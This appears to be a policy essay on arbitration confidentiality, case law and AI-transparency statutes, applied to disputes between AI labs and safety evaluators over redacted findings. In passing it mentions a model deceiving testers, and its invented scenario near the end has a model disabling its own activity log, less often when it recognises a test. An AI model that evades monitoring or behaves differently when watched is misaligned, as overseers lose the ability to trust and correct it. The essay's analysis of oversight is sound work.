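The Bangladesh tribunal had to decide how much the public could know because the Accord did not settle the question and the arbitration rules settled only part of it. Many businesspeople would expect confidentiality to be automatic. *The Duty of Confidentiality Within the Global Landscape* (Yu, 2020) cites a 2010 study in which half the respondents wrongly believed that arbitration is confidential even when neither the rules nor the contract contains a confidentiality clause, and another 12% did not know.

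Whether an evaluator may talk about its case afterwards depends on the arbitration rules, the governing law and the contract.

### What the arbitration rules require

An arbitration clause usually names an institution and adopts its rules. American companies often choose the American Arbitration Association (AAA) or JAMS, and parties to international contracts often choose the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris or the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA). The table compares the AAA's *Commercial Rules* (2022), JAMS's general rules, JAMS's special rules for AI disputes (2024), the ICC's rules (2026), which took effect in June 2026, and the LCIA's rules (2020).

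| Rules | Who must keep the case secret | May a party talk if the contract is silent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA commercial rules | The institution and the arbitrator | Yes, unless the arbitrator orders otherwise |
| JAMS general rules | The institution and the arbitrator | Yes, subject to orders protecting sensitive information |
| JAMS AI rules | The institution, the arbitrator, the parties and their lawyers | No, with narrow exceptions |
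| ICC rules | The institution and the arbitrators | Yes, unless the tribunal orders otherwise |
| LCIA rules | The parties and the tribunal | No, with somewhat wider exceptions |

Under the AAA's statement of ethical principles, quoted by the American law firm Epstein Becker Green, parties "always have a right to disclose details of the proceeding" unless they have separately agreed not to. The ICC deliberately left the parties out of its new confidentiality rule, explaining that blanket secrecy may be unsuitable in disputes that involve states or matters of public interest. A dispute over a suppressed safety finding would arguably be such a dispute. But an ICC tribunal can impose confidentiality if either party requests it, and a lab would probably request it at the outset. The tribunal would then face much the same argument that the unions and brands had in The Hague.

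The LCIA's confidentiality rule covers awards, material the parties create for the case, and non-public documents the other side produces. A party may still disclose these if the law requires it to, if it needs them to assert or defend its rights, or if it is asking a court to enforce or overturn the award. The rule doesn't mention the existence of an arbitration, so a party might be free to reveal it. These rules may soon change, since the LCIA consulted on a revision between March and May 2026, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys (2026).

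JAMS's AI rules are the strictest of the five. They require the parties and their lawyers to "strictly maintain in confidence all details of the Arbitration and the Award". A lab and an evaluator could end up with these rules by accident, because they apply by default to any AI-related dispute that JAMS administers, unless the parties have chosen other rules. If an evaluation agreement simply sends disputes to JAMS, the evaluator's lawyer might assume that JAMS's general rules apply, which leave the parties free to talk, and discover only after winning that the AI rules governed the case.

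Some of the JAMS rules for AI disputes would be useful to both sides. If a case requires inspecting a model or its training data, the owner makes them available to experts in its own secure environment, and the experts may not take anything away. A standard protective order covers other confidential information. These provisions protect the lab's technology whether or not the outcome is secret. JAMS lets parties replace its procedures by agreement, so a contract could keep the secure inspections and drop the ban on discussing the award.

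### Australia: *Esso v Plowman*

If neither the contract nor the arbitration rules cover confidentiality, national law determines whether the arbitration is secret. The best-known ruling against automatic secrecy is the High Court of Australia's decision in *Esso Australia Resources v Plowman* on 7 April 1995.

Esso and BHP sold natural gas to two public utilities in the state of Victoria. The sellers wanted to raise their prices because of a change in taxes, the utilities refused, and the dispute went to arbitration. According to *Confidentiality in Arbitration* (Smit, 1995), Esso demanded that the utilities keep everything submitted in the case confidential from third parties, which would have included the state government. The state's energy minister asked the courts to rule that the utilities could pass the information on.

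The High Court sided with the minister. Chief Justice Mason accepted that arbitration hearings are private, but held that confidentiality is not an essential part of arbitration. He reasoned that complete secrecy was never achievable, because witnesses may talk, a party may have to inform its insurers or shareholders, and the award may end up in court. Companies that want secrecy can write it into their contract. He added that the public had a legitimate interest in these cases, because the result would probably affect what Victorians paid for energy. In Principle's *More on the confidentiality of arbitration* notes that the court was not unanimous.

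An evaluator could make good use of the first part of this reasoning. The public-interest part fits less well. A safety finding may matter far more to the public than a gas price does, but Mason's argument depended partly on the utilities being public bodies accountable to a minister, and neither METR nor Anthropic is one.

He also kept one limited duty of secrecy. If a tribunal compels a party to produce a document, the other side may use it only for the arbitration, as in ordinary litigation. In a dispute over withheld access, this duty would cover the lab's internal records, the evidence the public would most like to see. The evaluator could announce that it had won and outline its own case, but it could not publish what the lab had handed over.

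*Esso* no longer governs every case in Australia. Since 2015, a federal statute has made international arbitrations there confidential unless the parties opt out. The ruling is now most useful as an argument in places where the law is unsettled.

### England: *Emmott* and the choice not to codify

English courts, by contrast, read a duty of confidentiality into every arbitration agreement, even if the parties never thought about it. The leading modern statement of this rule is in the Court of Appeal's *John Forster Emmott v. Michael Wilson & Partners Limited* (2008).

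Emmott was a lawyer who had left Michael Wilson & Partners, a firm practising in Kazakhstan. The firm brought an arbitration against him in London over business it said he had diverted, and sued people it considered his associates in New South Wales and the British Virgin Islands. Emmott said the firm was telling the arbitrators something materially different from what it was telling the foreign judges, and he wanted to show those judges documents from the arbitration. The trial judge allowed it so that the foreign courts would not be misled, as the legal site InsureReinsure recounts, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

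Lord Justice Lawrence Collins described the duty of confidentiality as an implied term that is really a rule of arbitration law. He said disclosure is allowed if the parties consent, a court gives permission, it is reasonably necessary to protect a party's legitimate interests, or the interests of justice require it. He added that the public interest might also justify disclosure in some cases, but did not develop the point. According to the law firm CMS, the court thought arbitrators would often be the right people to decide such questions during a case.

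The settled exceptions to confidentiality would help an evaluator protect itself but would do little to inform the public. If a lab accused METR in court of inventing a grievance, METR could probably produce the award that proved otherwise. But an evaluator that wanted to tell the public why a paragraph had been missing from its report for six months would have to rely on the public-interest exception, which is the least developed. If a lab and an evaluator chose London for their arbitration and didn't address confidentiality, their case would therefore be largely secret.

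Parliament could have clarified this in the Arbitration Act 2025, which revised the main English statute, but chose not to. According to Hill Dickinson's *ICC Arbitration Rules 2026*, the main reason was that English common law already provided for confidentiality. The Law Commission, the public body that designed the reform, also doubted that a statute could list the exceptions well, and said that some kinds of arbitration arguably should not be secret at all. Its doubt about a list seems sensible, since one written in 2025 would be unlikely to have anticipated disputes about AI evaluations. But somebody will now have to litigate the public-interest exception to find out how far it goes, and an evaluator with a small legal budget won't want to do it.

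National laws on the confidentiality of arbitration are uneven. In France, for example, the relevant provisions make only the arbitrators' deliberations secret, though some case law suggests a limited general duty of confidentiality, according to Smellie's *Is arbitration confidential?*

### The United States: no duty until someone signs one

The Federal Arbitration Act contains no duty of confidentiality, and American courts have generally declined to create one. In *United States v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the federal government wanted documents from an ICC arbitration between a subsidiary of Panhandle, an American company, and Algeria's state oil company. Panhandle objected that arbitration is inherently confidential and that disclosure would frustrate the parties' expectations. *Solving the Arbitral Confidentiality Conundrum* recounts that Panhandle had to produce the documents because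 the federal court in Delaware found no duty of confidentiality without a contract, and found that the ICC's rules did not impose one on the parties.

A confidentiality clause changes this, but only until one side needs to go to court. Courts confirm arbitration awards, and American court files are normally open. Two federal appeals courts have taken noticeably different approaches to what happens next.

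*Baxter International v. Abbott Laboratories* (2002) began as an arbitration between two healthcare companies over a licence for an anaesthetic. Abbott won, and Baxter challenged the award in court. Both companies asked the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, to keep important documents sealed, partly because they had agreed to keep them confidential. Judge Easterbrook refused, holding that documents that influence a judge's decision are open to the public unless they contain something like a trade secret or a statute protects them. The companies had not explained how disclosure would hurt them, and their confidentiality agreement could not bind the public. The court later published its decision on the award, so anyone can now read what the arbitrators decided and why Baxter objected.

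In *Stafford v. IBM* (2023), the arbitration award stayed under seal. Elizabeth Stafford, a former IBM employee, won an age-discrimination arbitration under an agreement that required confidentiality. She asked a federal court in New York to confirm the award and unseal it. Her lawyers also represented other former IBM employees with similar claims, for whom the award would have been useful. IBM paid her in full soon after she filed. The trial judge confirmed the award and ordered it unsealed, but the Second Circuit reversed both decisions. It held that the case was moot because IBM's payment left nothing for a court to enforce. Because the case was moot, the public's right to see the award was weaker, and the court held that IBM's interest in confidentiality outweighed it, especially since the apparent purpose of the filing was to avoid the confidentiality agreement.

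The facts make the difference easier to accept. Baxter and Abbott had a live dispute that judges needed the documents to resolve, whereas Stafford had already been paid. Still, the result in *Stafford* gives a losing company a way to keep an award secret by complying quickly. The ruling kept other employees from learning how one of them had won against IBM.

An evaluator's award would often be harder to keep secret this way. If the arbitrator ordered a lab to restore a paragraph, the public would see the paragraph, even if it never learned why it had been missing. If the award required a year of access to internal models, the lab could not satisfy it quickly, and the evaluator would have a better reason to want a court order. An award of money alone would be much more like Stafford's.

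Secrecy also depends on where the evaluator files. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR are all based in California, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), federal courts have rarely been able to confirm awards between parties from the same state. A case between METR and either lab would probably go to a California state court. California's rules presume that court records are open, and a judge can't seal a record merely because the parties agree. The judge must find an interest that overrides public access, and seal no more than that interest requires. A contractual promise of secrecy can count as such an interest, but the party relying on it has to show that disclosure would probably cause real harm. A lab could show this for a description of its training methods, but would struggle to show it for the fact that it had lost.

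### What no clause can keep secret

Even the strictest arbitration rules allow disclosures that the law requires. JAMS exempts disclosures required by a law or a court, and the LCIA exempts those a party has a legal duty to make. Trans-Lex's *XIV.5.1*, an entry in an online collection of commercial-law principles, states the duty of secrecy broadly but makes an exception for a party's legal duties to third parties, "especially an official authority of a state".

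A private contract is therefore no defence to a valid subpoena. If Congress had followed Mowshowitz's suggestion and demanded METR's full November report from Anthropic, Anthropic could not have refused by citing its agreement with METR. In practice, though, a legislature or regulator has to know that a document exists before it can demand it, and a secret arbitration leaves few clues.

Voluntary reports to the authorities have narrower protection. Under a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, nobody may use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Both rules cover individuals in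 general, so they would protect a researcher at METR as well as one at Anthropic. (The 2016 Act removes liability under trade-secret law and doesn't mention breach of contract, though a court would probably hesitate to punish such a report by another route.)

Both rules also require a suspected violation of law, and many alarming findings don't involve one. Usually no law is broken when a model deceives its testers, or when a lab deletes the paragraph describing the deception. If the lab has told investors or the public something false about the model, the evaluator's staff have a much stronger case.

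### What the AI laws add for evaluators

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, does more to make labs publish their own accounts than to make evaluators' findings public. A large developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, explain in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It doesn't have to publish what the evaluators wrote. A lab could comply by saying that an evaluator had tested the model for three weeks and leaving out that the evaluator disagreed with the lab's conclusion, as long as the resulting statement was not materially misleading.

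The law handles redactions better than most evaluation agreements do. When a developer publishes the required documents, it may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety. But it must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. These duties apply only to the developer's own framework and reports, so they don't cover the cuts in METR's assessments.

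SB 53's whistleblower section bars developers from using contracts to prevent certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general or federal authorities. It covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on Anthropic's risk team would probably qualify, but a METR researcher doing much the same work with much the same access would not, because METR employs her. California's general whistleblower statute might stop METR from punishing her for reporting someone else's lawbreaking, but it wouldn't stop Anthropic from ending METR's access or suing METR.

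SB 53 requires California's emergency-services office to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. Evaluators could presumably use it, but the law doesn't expressly release them from their contracts if they do. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Evaluators make many of their findings in tests designed to provoke the behavior in question, but deception by a model counts only if it occurs outside such a test, subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, and demonstrably increases catastrophic risk.

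Amendments in early 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, close to California's law. It too requires large developers to describe their use of outside evaluators but not to publish the evaluators' reports. The Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects whistleblowers who work for a company as employees or individual independent contractors. A lone consultant testing a lab's model might therefore qualify. The staff of an organisation like METR or Transluce might not, because they work for that organisation rather than the lab.

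The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories generally commit to using independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must give the EU's AI Office any available reports from those evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. This condition weakens the commitment a good deal, because the lab itself negotiates those obligations.

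The Code gives more protection to evaluators who study a model after release. Signatories promise to give some of them free access and not to take legal or retaliatory action over their findings, if the evaluators follow certain rules of conduct. A lab's disclosure procedure may not delay publication for more than 30 business days unless, for example, publishing would materially increase the risk. By contrast, OpenAI's published 2025 terms set no deadline for approval. The Code's protections are part of its scheme for monitoring released models, and they don't obviously extend to a team working under contract inside the company on unreleased models. An evaluator also can't enforce the Code in its own name.

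EU whistleblower law has a different scope from California's. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, which should include an evaluator's staff. A person who reports a breach to the authorities does not break a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. The directive forbids retaliation such as cancelling a contract for services early, and it can also protect the organisation the person works for. No agreement can waive these rights, and the directive explicitly applies this rule to arbitration agreements signed before a dispute.

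On paper, this comes close to what an evaluator would need to report a lab without losing its access. But it has two large gaps: the report must concern a breach of EU law, and the directive protects going to the press only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure by the authorities to act. It is also unclear how much the directive would help an American evaluator in a dispute with an American lab under a California contract, and nobody seems to have tested this.

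### Where the secrecy in a lab's dispute would come from

If an evaluator wins an award under the AAA's rules and its arbitration clause contains no confidentiality term, arbitration law allows it to discuss the award publicly. Any restriction would come from the evaluation agreement. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition of confidential information, for example, the evaluator might breach the agreement by explaining which promise OpenAI had broken or what the disputed paragraph was about.

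The same terms would bind an evaluator that sued in court. The public would still learn more from a lawsuit, because the complaint would normally go on the open record with the parties' names and an outline of the dispute, and the judge would seal only what needed sealing. When the parties choose arbitration, the public mainly loses early notice that a dispute exists and a published decision that other evaluators could use. Under the AAA's or the ICC's rules, the contract could restore most of that with a sentence allowing either side to disclose the case's existence, general subject and result. That sentence would be essential under JAMS's AI rules or in London.

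Settlement is harder to deal with. Both Accord cases were settled, and the exact terms of the first are still confidential. A lab that expects to lose can offer an evaluator what it most wants, such as better access to the next model, in exchange for silence about the last one. The evaluator may sincerely think this is a good trade. A lawsuit can end with the same bargain, but by then the complaint is already public.

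An evaluation agreement could provide that no settlement may limit the evaluator's right to tell readers about refused access or missing text. That would make such a settlement more awkward to propose. But if the lab and the evaluator both preferred silence, they could still agree to change the contract, and nobody else would have standing to object.

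## How investor-state arbitration was opened to the public

Governments and foreign investors could once keep their disputes about environmental and health laws mostly confidential, much as a lab and an evaluator could now do with a dispute about a safety report. States took more than a decade to open part of that system to the public.

Investor-state arbitration comes from treaties in which countries promise to treat each other's investors fairly and not to seize their property without compensation. An investor that thinks its host government has broken such a promise can claim compensation before a panel of arbitrators. There were 1,463 known cases by the end of 2025, according to *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. The procedure, including its privacy, came from commercial arbitration.

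The claims, however, were often about public policy. Under NAFTA, the former trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, Ethyl Corporation challenged a Canadian ban on importing a fuel additive, and Canada settled for $13 million. Metalclad won an award against Mexico, which had refused a permit for a hazardous-waste facility. Methanex, a Canadian company, claimed $1 billion from the United States because California had banned a petrol additive. Taxpayers paid if their government lost, and a government that feared a claim might drop a useful law. Yet the public often had no right to read the arguments. Campaign groups called this undemocratic law-making (Hafner-Burton, Puig and Victor, *Against Secrecy*, 2017).

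Both governments and investors defended secrecy. Governments at first wanted it because a public dispute could damage their reputation with other investors. Philip Morris, which brought claims against Australia and Uruguay over their tobacco-marketing laws, resisted the release of legal briefs and transcripts because it feared a "trial by media". A lab accused of hiding a safety finding would probably raise a similar objection, and the objection would be fair if reporters covered the accusation but ignored an award that cleared the lab.

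The first reforms were modest. In 2001 the three NAFTA governments declared that the agreement imposed no general duty of confidentiality. In 2006 ICSID, the World Bank body that handles most known investment cases, let outsiders attend hearings unless either side objected. It also began to publish excerpts from an award's legal reasoning when either side blocked publication of the whole award.

### What the 2014 rules make public

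IISD, a sustainable-development institute, points out that most older arbitration rules required neither confidentiality nor disclosure. UNCITRAL's Transparency Rules, which took effect on 1 April 2014, made openness the default (UNCITRAL, 2014). The investor and the government can no longer keep a case private just by agreeing to, because they can set the rules aside only if the treaty lets them.

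| Material | What happens to it |
| --- | --- |
| Names of the parties, economic sector and treaty | The UN registry publishes them promptly after it receives the notice of arbitration |
| Claims, defences and other written arguments | The registry publishes them |
| The tribunal's orders, decisions and awards | The registry publishes them |
| Hearing transcripts | The registry publishes them if they exist |
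| Witness statements and expert reports | The registry publishes them if anyone asks the tribunal |
| Exhibits | The tribunal decides whether and how to release them |
| Hearings | Open, except for parts that would reveal protected information |

Publishing the names at the outset may be the most useful of these steps, because a case's existence can then hardly stay secret. The Accord brands had wanted to keep even that from the public. But the list does not include settlement agreements, so if the parties settle privately, the public can read the claim and the defence but may never learn how the case ended.

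The registry is a free online database. According to UNCITRAL's *Transparency Registry*, it relies entirely on voluntary contributions, which the EU and Germany are providing until the end of 2027.

Outsiders can also apply to submit a written argument. They must disclose any connection with either side and name anyone who helped with the submission or gave them substantial support in either of the previous two years. The tribunal considers whether the applicant has a significant interest in the case and would add knowledge that the parties lack. In an AI dispute, a second evaluator could explain why a missing test result mattered, but it would have to disclose whether it had used free tokens from the lab.

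### Who decides what stays secret

The rules protect confidential business information, information that the treaty or the applicable law shields from disclosure, and information whose release would impede law enforcement. The tribunal decides whether a passage qualifies after consulting the parties. It sets deadlines for requesting protection and a procedure for marking and removing protected text. It can also delay publication that might hamper evidence gathering or expose witnesses, lawyers or arbitrators to intimidation.

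The rules do not define "confidential business information", so tribunals may disagree about what it covers. But a party that wants to withhold a passage must fit it into one of the protected categories, and these do not include information that is merely embarrassing.

A party that loses an argument over redaction can still withdraw all or part of the document from the record, if it introduced the document voluntarily. The withdrawn information stays secret, but the party can no longer rely on it as evidence. This seems fair, and it might reassure a lab that it could defend itself without disclosing its files to competitors. This option presumably does not cover documents that the tribunal has ordered a party to produce.

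Governments kept a stronger exception for themselves. The rules do not require a state to publish information if the state "considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so the tribunal does not make that judgment. The state's own law also determines which of its other information is protected. The tribunal must step in if someone's conduct would wholly undermine the aim of openness, which is a high threshold.

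### How many states chose openness

The 2014 rules apply automatically only to cases brought under both UNCITRAL's arbitration rules and a treaty concluded since April 2014. Most investment treaties are older. The Mauritius Convention, which the UN adopted in December 2014 and which took effect in October 2017, lets states extend the rules to those treaties, whichever arbitration rules the investor chooses. The transparency rules then apply if both the host state and the investor's home state have joined the convention, or if only the host state has joined and the investor agrees.

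Few states have joined. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Transparency in Treaty-based Investor-State Arbitration*, in its May 2026 version, lists 25 signatories, of which ten have ratified: Australia, Benin, Bolivia, Cameroon, Canada, the Gambia, Iraq, Mauritius, Switzerland and the EU. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany signed on the first day, in March 2015, but none has ratified. The EU's ratification in September 2025 was the first in four years, and it excludes some cases under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments.

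States have accepted openness more readily in new treaties, where it is the default, than by ratifying the Mauritius Convention. UNCITRAL (2025) reviewed about 200 investment treaties reported since 2014 and found that 127 included the Transparency Rules and 71 excluded them, though 17 of the 71 had some openness provisions of their own. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ratifying a separate treaty takes political effort and leaving a default alone takes almost none. That difference is a good reason to make openness the default in an evaluation agreement.

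The figure of 127 treaties probably overstates how many disputes will be open. Those treaties bring in the Transparency Rules by referring to UNCITRAL's arbitration rules, and only 42 of them have further openness provisions for cases under other rules. Under the rest, an investor that can choose its procedure may be able to choose a less open one. ICSID administered a record 363 cases in the year to June 2026 and provided services in 12 under UNCITRAL's rules, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026). Other institutions, including the Permanent Court of Arbitration, also handle UNCITRAL cases. ICSID has also become somewhat more open. Since 2022 it has treated a party as consenting to publication of an award unless that party objects within 60 days.

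### The Hague Rules: openness between private parties

The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, launched in December 2019, offer a similar procedure for disputes that need not involve a state, such as a union's claim against a clothing brand. Ratner and Kriebaum (2025), in *Salient BHR issues in The Hague Rules on BHR Arbitration*, write that the drafters drew on the debate over investor-state arbitration and significantly improved on UNCITRAL's ordinary rules on openness and the choice of arbitrators. The new articles on openness closely follow the 2014 Transparency Rules, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Roll Out the Red Carpet* (2019). They cover public hearings and the publication of information and documents, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration keeps the published record by default.

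BCLP's *The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration* (2020) describes the whole section on transparency as waivable, and Allens' *The new Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration* (2020) notes that the parties must opt out expressly. They may also change other provisions that don't suit their dispute. Under the 2014 rules, two governments decide on openness in their treaty before any investor has a complaint. No government plays that role in a private contract, so the company with the most to hide can ask to remove the section during drafting.

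No arbitration under the Hague Rules appears to have become public. A secret one is possible because parties can opt out of the default disclosure, but any other case would have left a public record. The rules' clearest influence so far may be on the International Accord's 2021 labour rules.

A lab and an evaluator could probably adopt the Hague Rules by naming them in their contract. The rules don't define "business and human rights", so if both sides had agreed to use them, neither would be likely to succeed in arguing that a dispute over a safety report falls outside them. The rules also provide for an emergency arbitrator. The default tribunal of three human-rights specialists would be less suitable, so the contract should replace at least one of them with a technical expert.

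### Does openness slow cases or prevent settlements?

There is little evidence either way. Hafner-Burton and colleagues analysed ICSID cases that had ended by April 2012, counting each claimant in a case separately, for a total of 339 observations. They recorded whether the full outcome was public and whether the case had settled, then tested which features were statistically associated with secrecy.

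About 40% of outcomes were secret, roughly three-quarters of them because the case had settled. In the model, the chance of a secret outcome was about 35% for cases filed from 1995 onwards and 50% for cases filed after 2005, although ICSID was trying to become more open during that time. The reforms had no statistically significant relationship with settlement.

The study is decent evidence that optional openness achieves little, but it provides almost no evidence about compulsory openness. The reforms it covered let either party block publication of an award, and its data stop two years before the Transparency Rules took effect. The study also does not show that openness rules backfire. It measured reform by counting the years since 2001, so the result could reflect anything else that changed over the same period, and Hafner-Burton and colleagues say they cannot establish cause.

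In the same study, a state that had never publicly lost a case had less than a one-in-five chance of a secret outcome. The chance rose to about half after two public losses, and secrecy was nearly certain after four or more. If companies react in the same way, a lab that had lost one published award would fight much harder to keep the next one secret.

Cases in which enforcing the award might require a national court were less likely to end in secrecy and less likely to settle. This might mean the prospect of exposure discourages settlement, but many of those cases arose under NAFTA and may have differed in other ways.

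The experience of the Italian construction group Salini-Impregilo is somewhat reassuring for an evaluator that fears one claim would end its relationship with a lab. The group brought seven ICSID cases, five of which ended without a final ruling, and kept working in all five countries it had sued. After it settled a highway dispute with an Argentine province, it won a $473 million contract from the country's water utility. The parties have never confirmed that the settlement and the contract were connected. Argentina needed someone to build its infrastructure, however, and a lab may not need a particular evaluator. The sequence also shows why a settlement can be hard to judge from its text alone, since the real reward may come later under another contract.

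No study seems to have compared the cost and speed of open and closed cases. *2021 Empirical Study* (Hodgson, Kryvoi and Hrcka, 2021) examines the costs, damages and duration of investor-state cases but has no chapter on openness. Redaction certainly takes lawyers' time, but it is unclear whether it adds much to the total bill.

Some specialists doubt that openness is worthwhile. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Social Cost of Secrecy in International Investment Arbitration* quotes Loukas Mistelis's view that court-like transparency "would not benefit the arbitration process or the disputing parties". He may be right about the parties, but the case for openness rests mainly on its benefit to everyone else. Hafner-Burton and colleagues would still allow settlements, but they propose requiring much more disclosure of what settlements contain, with narrow exceptions for matters such as confidential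 business practices.

### What labs and evaluators could borrow

The tribunal's power to decide what counts as confidential is the most useful feature to copy. Under a test like UNCITRAL's, Anthropic would have had to persuade a neutral tribunal that each passage it cut from METR's November assessment contained protected information. The analysis of research bottlenecks would probably have qualified, but a sentence that merely embarrassed the company would not.

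UNCITRAL's test covers only documents in the arbitration. An evaluation agreement would need a publication clause that applied the same test to the evaluator's report. Otherwise, the tribunal might publish an award about a paragraph that was still withheld from readers of the report.

Labs would probably also ask for the security exception that governments have. Some protection is needed, but much of what evaluators find relates to security, so a lab that could invoke the exception on its own judgment would regain most of the redaction right it had just given up. The tribunal should decide whether the exception applies, with advice from a security specialist if necessary, and keep the disputed passage hidden until then.

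It would be hard to get a lab to sign such a clause. In a 2025 survey of people involved in arbitration, White & Case found that 90% of respondents did not favour public hearings in commercial cases, while 59% supported publishing redacted awards in investor-state ones. A lab's lawyers are likely to see a dispute with an evaluator as a commercial case. If the evaluator insists on open hearings, the lab may refuse arbitration and offer only an internal escalation clause, like the one Transluce describes at OpenAI. The evaluator would probably do better to accept private hearings in return for early notice that a case exists and a published award with genuine secrets removed.

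Investors had less room to bargain than labs do, because an investor that wanted a treaty's protection had to accept the openness that came with it. A legislature could put labs in a similar position by requiring that arbitration awards be published under any evaluation agreement a lab cites as evidence that its models are safe. A lab could still refuse to sign an agreement with that requirement, but then it could not tell the public that outsiders had checked its work.

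## One disputed redaction, from breach to award

If a lab agrees to sensible publication terms and then breaks them, the terms' value to the evaluator depends on how quickly and cheaply somebody can enforce them. The example below is invented, although some of its terms resemble those of OpenAI's pilots.

An evaluator spends six weeks inside a lab, testing a model the lab is about to release. Their agreement, governed by California law, lets the lab remove trade secrets from the evaluator's report but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluator may tell readers that text is missing, but not what it was about. The main finding is that the model switched off its own activity log in 9% of long coding tasks, and did so less often when it seemed to recognise a test. A week before the release, the lab strikes out the whole finding, saying competitors could learn from it how the lab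 monitors its models.

The lab is partly right, since a description of the log might well be a trade secret. The 9% figure probably isn't one, and the bare fact that the model switched off a log almost certainly isn't. The right answer is probably to restore the finding without a technical detail or two, which a competent engineer could identify in an afternoon.

Suppose the redaction happens on day 0, the evaluator acts on day 1, and the release happens on day 7.

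| Route | First answer | Final answer | Basis for the figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalation inside the lab | Day 1 at the earliest | No deadline | Assumption |
| Court | About day 3 | Years, if the case goes to trial | One federal case in 2026 |
| Emergency arbitrator, then expedited arbitration | Day 6 to day 18 | About day 290 | One AAA case; ICC rules and averages |
| Emergency arbitrator, then highly expedited arbitration | Day 6 to day 18 | About day 130 | The same, but the second stage is too new to have a record |
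| Expert determination | Day 6 | Day 6 | Deadlines in the invented agreement |

Most of the available figures come from the ICC and the AAA, which are reporting on themselves and want parties to choose them. The court figure is even weaker evidence because it comes from a single case.

### Asking the lab to reconsider

The evaluator first goes to its contact at the lab. This takes only staff time and could end the dispute on day 1 if the contact agrees to keep the 9% and cut the description of the log. Otherwise the evaluator can try the executives and then a board committee, as Transluce can at OpenAI. Nobody has to answer by a set date, so with a week to go, the lab gets what it wants if it takes longer than that to decide.

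A deadline would fix much of this. The parties could agree that a passage stays in the report unless the lab explains within three days which trade secret it contains. The lab's lawyers would worry about a secret being published because somebody was on holiday, but the lab can avoid that by assigning two people to the review.

The two sides could also hire a mediator, who helps them negotiate but can't decide the dispute. The ICC reports that its mediations cost an average of $34,000 in 2025 (ICC, 2026), which seems expensive for a dispute over one paragraph.

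### Asking a judge

The evaluator may still be able to go to court at this stage despite an arbitration clause. The ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026) allow a party to ask a judge for temporary measures before the arbitrators receive the file, without giving up its right to arbitrate.

Judges can act within days. On 29 July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal judge to block a Minnesota law against "nudify" apps, three days before the law took effect. The judge refused about two days later, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to file, Techdirt reports. An evaluator that spent a month on escalation instead of filing on day 1 might also be accused of waiting.

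The evaluator would have a different problem, because a temporary order is supposed to keep things as they are until the court can decide the case. An order letting the evaluator publish would effectively decide the case, since nobody can unpublish the finding if the lab later wins. Few judges would grant one after reading a few pages of argument. The evaluator also couldn't easily ask the judge to delay the release, because its contract gives it no say over that. Even a party with a more direct contractual claim can fail to stop an imminent event. A New York federal judge let Floyd Mayweather fight a kickboxer although a broadcaster claimed that this broke his contract to fight Mike Tyson, according to Law360's *Broadcaster Can't Block Mayweather Fight Before Tyson Event*.

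Going to court would at least put the dispute on the public record, though the struck text would be sealed. Readers might then learn before the release that the evaluator was contesting a redaction, even if the judge denied the request on day 3.

### Asking an emergency arbitrator

The ICC normally appoints an emergency arbitrator within two days of an application, and the arbitrator has 15 days from receiving the file to make an order. In the example, the order would come by about day 18, eleven days after the release. Romeo (2023), of the AAA, explains in *ADR* that the AAA appoints an arbitrator in one business day and the arbitrator sets a timetable within two more. The AAA has no fixed deadline for the order.

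Emergency arbitrators at the ICC made 25 orders in 2025, dismissing 15 applications and granting six in full and four in part. Such applications are rare. The AAA received 106 in 2022, about 1% of its business cases, according to the American Inns of Court. Neither set of figures can be used to predict how an AI evaluator would fare, since most of these disputes are about matters such as construction and franchises.

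A closer comparison is Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. She had signed a severance agreement that barred her from disparaging the company. Meta filed at the AAA on 7 March 2025 and obtained an order against her on 12 March, according to *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), written by her lawyers at Selendy Gay. The emergency arbitrator found that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing.

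At that speed, the evaluator would have an answer on day 6, a day before the release. But the evaluator would be asking for permission to speak, whereas Meta was asking the arbitrator to stop someone from speaking. A lab can easily present an order of silence as keeping things as they are, and the arbitrator can lift the order later, at least in theory. Emergency arbitration therefore probably suits labs better than evaluators. Romeo's list of real applications begins with a request to enforce a confidentiality order before the other side could reveal a settlement in court.

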